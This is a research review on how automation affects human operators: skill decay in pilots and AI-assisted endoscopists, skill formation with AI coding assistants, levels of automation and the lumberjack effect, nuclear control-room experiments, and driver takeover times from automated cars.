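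The cause of the gap is hard to identify because the two groups in the table differed in more than recent practice. The captains had less of it, but they were also twenty years older, had been out of flight school longer, and flew a different aircraft that was more than four times as heavy. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying. Haslbeck and colleagues attribute the gap to everyday flying, partly because the airline's training normally covers the same content for both groups over time, but the recent simulator sessions could still explain some of it.

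According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Ebbatson's 2009 analysis found that flying by hand in the few weeks before a test affected performance more than the hours accumulated over a career. Casner and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ebbatson and others for the claim that the loss of skill amounts to "rustiness" and causes few errors that matter in operation.

Haslbeck and Hörmann later tested a larger sample for *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a similar approach by hand. They concluded that automation erodes fine control, and recommended either training long-haul crews in manual skills or scheduling them for some short-haul flights.

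Much of the apparent disagreement with Casner and colleagues, who found hand control mostly intact, comes from how the researchers counted errors. Casner and colleagues recorded a deviation from the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues used the licensing limit of one dot, which is well short of the end, so a pilot could be "intact" by the first standard and still fail the second. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, also used a licensing standard and found that 30 airline pilots fell below it on basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They had rated their skills higher than their flying justified, so pilots may not notice that they are out of practice.

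These studies suggest that disuse makes manual control less precise but doesn't destroy it, and that recent practice matters more than a long career. But each study compared different pilots at one time, so none shows that any individual got worse. Pilots who end up on long-haul routes may differ from the others in ways nobody measured. To observe decay, researchers would have to test the same pilots before they moved to long-haul flying and again a year or two later.

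The comparisons also don't show how fast skills fade. The 1971 experiment covered a measured interval of four months, but its pilots had stopped flying altogether. The rate is unknown for pilots who fly every week but mostly watch the automation.

### Doctors who got used to AI

A study of Polish doctors seems to show a decline in skill within three months. In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres introduced it in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

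Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were highly experienced, with an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

The study by Budzyń and colleagues was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the study had no data on how long each search took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third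 of the patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general time trends as possible explanations. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could happen if luck had helped raise those initial rates.

The examinations with AI are another reason to doubt that the doctors lost unaided skill. They found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier, although randomised trials estimate that the software raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. This shortfall might be chance. But a heavier workload or healthier patients would have lowered the rate both with and without AI, while a loss of unaided skill should mostly affect the examinations without it.

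Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so they were hardly out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general time trend on the grounds that such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months, but this counts equally against a loss of skill through AI. They also suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which sounds more like complacency than loss of skill.

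In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had shifted their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure where the doctors' effort went, so the proposed shift is also a guess. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

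A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The result is precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely.

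The two results may still be compatible. The Polish doctors were alternating between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegians had given AI up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. The studies also measured different outcomes. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, which suggests that the doctors mainly missed less serious growths. The Norwegian study left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have failed to detect a similar decline.

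In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, treats this as reassuring. But doctors may have improved with experience during the study's three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Learning with the answer at hand

In all these studies, most participants already had the skill. A beginner who hands the work to a machine may never acquire it. Researchers test for skill loss by checking whether people got worse, but that test would miss beginners, who may improve and still learn less than they would have without help. Beginners also need a different remedy, since a short refresher won't help someone who never learned the skill.

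Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a fairly large difference (0.74 standard deviations). They were not significantly faster on average, although all 26 finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The people without AI had run into more errors, and they probably learned from having to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill a programmer most needs when checking AI-written code.

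How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
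| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, so the table does not prove that asking would have helped the others.

Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured what they learned in about an hour, not what they would know after a year in the job. They were not new to programming. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, calls them "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The result applies to experienced people learning a new tool, and the effect may be worse or better for people learning to program.

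Later studies mostly agree but have similar weaknesses. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. People requested help more when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse in the final phase. But people who struggle are more likely to ask for help, so requests may partly reflect slow learning rather than cause it.

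*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Skill tended to grow more slowly where a user's practice record showed a stronger sign of AI use, except among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that the competitions select people who use AI to support their practice rather than to avoid it. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that the elite users would have improved anyway.

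According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate work but leaves their later unaided ability the same or worse, depending on how they use it. These experiments are small and short. Records of AI use at work cover far more people but don't show what those people can do without it, so nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills on a large scale.

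### Operators who have never done the work by hand

Bainbridge worried more that later generations would never acquire skills than that their skills would fade. Studies of pilots support her indirectly. All 16 pilots that Casner and colleagues tested had done considerable hand flying early in their training, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce it. The most reassuring result about hand control therefore comes from pilots who had the experience that Bainbridge expected later generations to lack.

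The learning experiments support her more directly. People who let the assistant do the work learned less about the work, as did those who only monitored in Kessel and Wickens's transfer experiment. But both experiments were short, and neither involved operators who had spent years supervising a real process.

Doing the work by hand may not always be necessary. The two programmers who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result had the highest average score of any group. Two people are too few to prove much, and a quiz on code doesn't test whether someone can run a plant in an emergency. But people may be able to learn diagnosis and planning by studying a machine's work closely, if they have the time and a reason to do it. That seems less likely for hand control, which depends on feeling how the process responds.

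Her concern is therefore plausible and has some experimental support, but nobody has tested it as she stated it. A direct test would give the same unfamiliar fault to operators who ran a plant by hand before its automation and to colleagues hired afterwards, then compare their performance. The test would have to take place while some of the operators with manual experience were still working.

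## Does more automation make failures harder to recover from?

A designer who worries about operators losing attention, awareness or skill can automate part of the job and leave the rest to a person. If recovery gets harder with every part the computer takes over, the designer has to give up some everyday efficiency to keep operators able to step in. If the harm comes from automating only one or two parts, the designer can automate the others with little effect on recovery.

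### Ten levels and four functions

Endsley and Kaber's scale covers four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Assigning each function to the person, the computer or both gives 81 possible combinations, and the scale uses ten of them.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
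| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
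| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Three of the steps up the scale increase the computer's role in one function and reduce it in another. From level 3 to level 4, for example, the computer begins to help generate options but no longer does all the implementing. The same kind of trade-off occurs from level 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8. It is therefore safer to describe a system by the functions its computer performs than by its level on the scale.

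### Handing back the boxes

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels in their 1997 experiment with the coloured boxes. A second paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), describes the same scale and kind of task, also with thirty participants, and the 1997 paper cites it as under review. The two papers therefore almost certainly report the same experiment.

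In the two trials without SAGAT freezes, the automation "failed" three times at random intervals, and students had to play by hand for one minute each time. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for each box that reached the centre.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. But the fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8, so even for routine work, the best level depended on which measure was used.

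After a failure, students who had been working at level 3 or level 8 took the longest to regain control and dealt with the fewest boxes by hand. At both levels, they could queue up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and had lost track of the present ones.

This result counts against the idea that every increase in automation makes recovery worse, because recovery should then have been worst at levels 9 and 10. Students at level 3 also still made every choice themselves, but they seem to have been hurt by making those choices well before the computer acted on them. The handovers were also frequent enough for students to expect them, so the game is a poor model of a rare failure.

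"More automation" can also mean automation that is on more of the time. Kaber tested this in his dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, with another thirty participants, who also had to watch gauges as a second task. The share of time under automation had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level of automation. It mainly affected workload and how well people watched the gauges.

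### Eighteen experiments together

Other experiments have produced conflicting results, often with few participants. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing whether a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

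They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system, for instance, might point out abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or extended to a later one. In each experiment, they ranked manual work 0 and gave the automated versions higher ranks in order of how automated they were.

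Onnasch and her colleagues then ranked the same versions by their results, treating two versions as tied unless their results differed significantly. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance improved with every increase in automation, −1 if it got worse every time, and 0 if there was no consistent relation. If an experiment had three versions and the most automated one did better than the other two, which tied, tau is 0.82.

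| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the first is well supported. The p-values for performance after a breakdown (0.03) and situation awareness (0.049) come from one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither would reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. More automation worsened performance in five of the nine experiments on breakdowns, while the other four showed little relation or a slight improvement.

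Ranks also don't show how large an effect is. An experiment in which automation adds a second to recovery time scores the same as one in which it adds a minute, as long as both differences are significant. The awareness scores are also partly based on errors such as following an aid's wrong advice, so John Flach's charge of circularity could apply to them.

The box game is one of the 18, and its scores show how much depends on the coding. Its tau for performance after a breakdown is 0.025, close to zero, although recovery clearly differed between levels. Its tau for workload is +0.80, meaning that workload rose with automation, but the 1999 abstract reports lower workload when the computer did the selecting, which happens at the top of the scale. If the workload score has the wrong sign, the overall evidence that automation reduces workload is somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

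### The step from analysis to choice

The most useful claim in the meta-analysis is that harm grows sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people remember better what they have produced themselves, so someone who has to choose each action keeps a better picture of the process. Endsley and Kiris had made a similar argument about active processing.

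The −0.90 comes from very little data. According to the meta-analysis's list of results, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both with student participants, and two of them co-wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysts found the pattern by searching for anything that might explain the differences between studies, so it needs to be tested on new data.

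A later experiment gives some support to the idea that people handle faults better when they keep the choice of action. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, used a simulated chemical plant with four versions of automation. In the intermediate version, the computer monitored the plant and proposed actions, the person chose one, and the computer carried it out. Full automation kept the plant closest to its targets in normal operation but led to poorer awareness and worse results after faults. The intermediate version was about as good as manual control at handling faults.

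Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots fly a simulator while watching instruments and attacking targets. They responded to instrument changes faster when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did the whole targeting task. Full automation should have made them faster by reducing their workload. But Hancock told the pilots they would have to report how many targets the fully automatic system had destroyed correctly, and checking its work may have slowed them more than losing the decision did. The experiment also measured performance on the pilots' other tasks, not how well they took over targeting after a failure.

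Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that no level of automation is best for everything. They advised designers to keep people involved in both choosing and carrying out actions where failures are a serious concern. This is more specific than the older advice to use a medium level. It has to be, because Kaber and Endsley's level 3 shows that a person can make all the choices and still be looking at the wrong part of the task when the automation stops.

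### What is the trade-off worth?

Even a real trade-off does not by itself tell a designer to automate less. Take two systems with invented scores:

| | Routine | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | 80 | 70 |
| High automation | 95 | 30 |

High automation gains 15 points in routine running and loses 40 in a failure. If failures fill a share *f* of the time, the two systems have the same average when

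15 × (1 − *f*) = 40 × *f*

which gives *f* = 15/55, or about 27%. Nobody would keep a system that failed a quarter of the time, so high automation wins easily on these figures.

Suppose that a failure under high automation is a catastrophe with a score of −10,000. The loss is then 10,070 points, and the break-even share is 15/10,085, or about 1 in 670. Low automation is better if failures are more common than that. If a system is in failure for only a ten-millionth of the time, low automation is better only if the loss is more than about 150 million points.

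So the designer has to know how bad a failure would be and how often failures will happen. The meta-analysis can't provide either, because it uses only ranks. The example also assumes that both systems fail equally often, but better automation may prevent many failures. And it considers only the average outcome, although a hospital or a nuclear regulator may reasonably refuse a small chance of disaster even when accepting it would give a better average outcome.

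### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the trade-off applies to complex work. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the other four and found no consistent pattern. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and had no significant effect in two. Only one of the four measured manual performance after a breakdown, and more automation had no significant effect on it.

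That is too little evidence to count against the trade-off either. One of the four studies had six participants and another had three in each condition, so both could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. The only one that measured a breakdown tested 20 air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers tended to do better without the aid than with it once it had become unreliable, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

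Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts came from reanalysing four studies in realistic nuclear simulators, and they summarised the results in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In the most automated of these studies, from 2009, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts had examined each one, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. However, the automation was always at a high level, so the study can't show whether a lower level would have been better.

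Two of the other studies tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a series of steps and can carry out some of them. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on operators' awareness, their workload or how they handled failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning's main test of the lumberjack effect appears in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of licensed operators tested a plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and once with each of three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve stuck open. More automation did not make the crews measurably worse at dealing with the valve or change their workload. Their situation awareness rose, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall.

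### Did the automation fail?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the nuclear experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. A proper test, they argued, would require the procedure system itself to stop or suggest a wrong step. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one might help more.

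This is their best point, but the experiment is still relevant. On China Airlines flight 006, an engine failed while the autopilot kept working, and the captain still fell out of the loop. Operators need to notice faults in both the process and the automation. The experiment gives some evidence that automated procedures don't stop a trained crew from doing that, but it can't show what the crew would do if the procedures were wrong.

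Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness, in which operators rated the importance of various plant readings after each scenario. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the ratings may reflect general knowledge of the plant. By the end of a scenario, operators may also have worked out things they had not known when the valve stuck. SAGAT would have avoided both problems.

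The operators' ratings are hard to reconcile with Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion. With more automation, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the system. In the 2018 summary, these results are statistically stronger (p = 0.01 or less) than the rise in awareness (p = 0.05). People can misjudge their own performance, as Gillen's overconfident pilots did, so the ratings do not prove that the crews did worse. But licensed operators know the job well, and their complaints deserve at least as much weight as the rise in awareness, which is a borderline result from a doubtful questionnaire.

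Wickens and colleagues' last two objections were that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and still warn designers that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking.

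That warning is fair, but it doesn't establish their claim that the trade-offs are "absent". A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To tell which, we would need to know how large a loss of performance the data can rule out.

### Should designers give up on levels?

Researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation are useful to designers. David Kaber defended them in a 2018 article, and Jamieson and Skraaning's first paper was a reply to it. By their account, Kaber conceded that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results, that researchers should study real working environments, and that performance with automation depends on more than how people process information.

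But Kaber wanted to improve the levels rather than drop them. He thought finer distinctions would lead to better predictions, and that designers should not discard the levels before they have a replacement. He cited the scale of driving automation adopted by SAE International, an engineering standards body, as evidence that people find levels useful.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model which predicts badly isn't useful, and that the lack of a better one doesn't justify trusting it in a safety-critical design. Finer distinctions would also require a huge amount of data on human performance, which they do not expect anyone to collect. They noted that the SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although both act on the car's motion.

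According to a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began by training pilots to use a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. They abandoned this approach because pilots can switch on the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in many combinations, which don't form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

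One of the nuclear studies had the same problem. In 1998, experts sorted six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the controllers, safety devices and operators had done. They could justify almost any order, depending on whether they counted actions or time and which devices they included.

These are good reasons not to describe a whole plant or cockpit with one number. Another is that the 747 pilots controlled their speed worst when they steered by hand with the automatic throttle on, an arrangement that a simple scale would put in the middle. But the trade-off does not depend on the numbering. A designer can still ask whether operators recover more slowly when a computer has been choosing their actions, even if nobody can say what level the whole plant is on. The four functions are more useful than the ten levels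 for answering that question.

### Why the results differ

The laboratory and nuclear experiments differ in many ways, so expertise is only one possible explanation. Licensed operators know how their plant should behave, so they may need less recent practice to recognise a fault. They also worked in crews, where one person can notice what another has missed, while most of the students worked alone.

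The tasks differed too. Someone working through a checklist can stop, look at the plant and find the last completed step. In the box game the boxes kept moving, so any delay in catching up made the situation worse. Many of the laboratory experiments also gave people other tasks, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stop checking automation mainly when they are busy with something else. The nuclear crews seem to have had no competing task, so they could put any effort the automation saved into following the plant.

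The experiments also differed in what failed. In most of the laboratory experiments, the automation stopped or gave bad advice, whereas in the nuclear experiment it kept working. This difference alone could explain the conflicting results, even if expertise has no effect.

A better experiment would keep the licensed crews and the realistic simulator but have the procedure system recommend one wrong step, late in the session and without warning. Some crews would choose each step themselves, and others would let the computer choose. Crews would answer questions about the plant's state just before the error. If those who let the computer choose did no worse, that would be strong evidence against the lumberjack effect outside the laboratory. Running the same test with a stuck valve and a working procedure system would show how much of the disagreement comes from the kind of failure.

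## How long does it take to regain control?

An operator can respond correctly to a failure and still be too late. The nuclear crews had time to find their place in a procedure, but a driver who has to take over from an automated car on a motorway may have only a few seconds. Researchers have timed takeovers most closely in driving, partly because carmakers need to know how far ahead their sensors must detect hazards.

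### The stages of a takeover

A takeover has roughly six stages. The driver notices a warning or an odd movement of the car, looks at the road, understands the situation, chooses what to do, acts, and then stabilises the car. If the stages follow one another, the takeover succeeds when

noticing + looking + understanding + choosing + acting + stabilising < time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign that someone must intervene to the moment when it is too late. The stages of a takeover overlap, because drivers reach for the wheel while they are still looking, so the takeover takes somewhat less time than the stages would take one after another.

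*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, which describes a control system for automated cars, calculates the driver's time budget as the distance to the hazard minus a safety margin, divided by the speed. A car at 120 km/h covers 33.3 metres a second, so to give the driver seven seconds with no margin, the sensors have to recognise the hazard from at least 33.3 × 7 = 233 metres away. With a margin of 33 metres, the same sensors give the driver only six seconds.

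### Five seconds' warning or seven

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and they didn't need to watch the road, and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 15 minutes, the car ahead swerved and revealed an accident in their lane. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. Half had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven.

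The experiment counted a driver as having intervened once the wheel had turned 2° or the brake pedal had moved 10%, to exclude accidental touches. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, give the average as 2.1 seconds with the shorter warning and 2.9 seconds with the longer one. Gold and Bengler reported times for two earlier steps in 2014, also with a seven-second budget. Together, these figures give a rough timeline:

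| Event | Time after the warning | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Driver first looks at the road | 0.9 s | 30 m |
| Hands touch the wheel | 1.8 s | 60 m |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.9 s | 96 m |
| Car reaches the accident | 7.0 s | 233 m |

Sensors can time when a driver looks and acts, but nobody can observe when, in between, the driver finishes understanding the situation and choosing a response. The average driver in the table acts with 137 metres left and would have to brake at about 4 m/s² to stop in time. With the five-second warning, 97 metres remain and the driver would have to brake very hard, at about 5.7 m/s².

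A control group drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound. Gold and colleagues compared how hard each group braked or swerved:

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after automation | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First steering after automation | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

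Drivers given two extra seconds of warning took about one second longer to act. Their manoeuvres were slightly gentler, but the difference could be due to chance, since the analysis included only 15 people with the short warning and 13 with the long one. The contrast with manual driving is clearer. Drivers taking over from automation with seven seconds left swerved or braked about twice as hard as manual drivers with five. Few of them looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, which caused no collisions because the researchers had left the next lane empty.

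The manual drivers had been watching the road and the others had been looking at a screen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from that of distraction. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* comes closer, because its simulator experiment used automation that requires the driver to keep watching the road. With this automation, drivers still made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than when they drove by hand.

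Two seconds is too little time for most people to regain control. In an experiment summarized on the website of iMotions, a research software company, drivers were watching a video when the automation switched off. Few of those who had two seconds to respond got past the hazard safely, but most of those who had five or eight seconds did.

### Why an average takeover time can mislead

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 520 average takeover times. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same experiment show some of the reasons:

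| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Device in the driver's hands | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound added to a purely visual warning, or used instead of it | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no clear effect.

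The 2.72 seconds is hard to use because, as the first row shows, people who have more time take more time, perhaps to check their mirrors or sit up properly. A takeover time therefore reflects how hurried the driver was as well as how fast they could have been. A designer who sees an average of two seconds under an urgent warning can't conclude that two seconds is enough.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the car, then prompted them to take over when nothing was wrong. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the insurance publication Claims Journal (2017). Reading made people slower and more variable overall. But the news site Inverse gives the range as roughly 3 to 21 seconds for drivers who had been reading and 2 to 25 for those who had not, so the slowest takeover came from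 someone who had only been monitoring. Designers should therefore expect some drivers to need about 25 seconds at a planned motorway exit, but this is not a measure of how long a distracted person needs in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

The range matters even more in an emergency, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side. In Gold's seven-second group, the first steering movement came after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33. If these times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about 14% of drivers would still not have steered with two seconds left, and about 2% would not steer within the seven seconds. Thirteen people are too few to establish the true shape of the tail, and some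 drivers would brake first, but an average well under the limit still leaves room for a fair number of late responses. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't show which time budget is safe. Studies also leave people who never respond out of the average, which makes it look faster than it should.

Experiments can also give people more practice at taking over than they would get on the road, because a second takeover may come minutes after the first. In 2019, the self-driving company Waymo reported that people took over from its test cars in California 110 times, or once every 13,182 miles. At that rate, someone who travels 40 miles a day would take over about once in eleven months, so nearly every takeover would be like the first one in an experiment.

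Takeovers on real roads can be faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. The drivers were probably test drivers, who watch for trouble and expect to intervene, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading email would take over.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the experiments they compare, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds. In eight of the eleven experiments, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so the average buffer partly reflects which budgets they chose to test. Longer budgets also mean earlier warnings, which a driver who sees nothing wrong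 may mistake for false alarms and ignore.

### After the hands return

Drivers need time to regain full control after they touch the brake. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove them along a highway, then asked them to take over at events such as roadworks and sharp curves. After physically taking over, the drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. Schwarz and colleagues also cite earlier data suggesting that drivers may need up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

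At 120 km/h, a car travels 500 to 830 metres in 15 to 25 seconds. By this standard, nobody could complete all six stages within a seven-second time budget. But drivers in Gold's simulator needed only one rough lane change onto an empty lane to avoid the accident, and could settle the steering afterwards. On a bend or in dense traffic, drivers need accurate steering much sooner, so they have to do more of the stabilising within the time budget.

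Some of the unsteadiness may come from the events, since roadworks and sharp curves demand unusual steering from anyone. Schwarz and colleagues had no fully manual drive for comparison, because both main drives used automation. But their result agrees with the harsh manoeuvres and missing shoulder checks in Gold's experiment. A driver who reacts quickly may have taken the wheel before knowing what to do.

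### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Carmakers can check whether a driver is looking ahead and holding the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether that is enough. In two of their three experiments, 76 people supervised a Volvo on a test track for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told them that the car might not react to objects in its lane and that they would have to intervene if it didn't. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got reminders. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

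Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of these drivers. Those who crashed generally responded later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. The 30 drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel responded in much the same way as the 46 who were not. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object.

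These drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to avoid it themselves. The students who opened every necessary gauge and still accepted a wrong diagnosis made a similar mistake.

The participants who hit something said they had trusted the car, but people may prefer to give that explanation after a crash. A safety driver sat in the back seat, so participants may have expected someone to step in before anything serious happened. The groups of 30 and 46 were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from holding the wheel.

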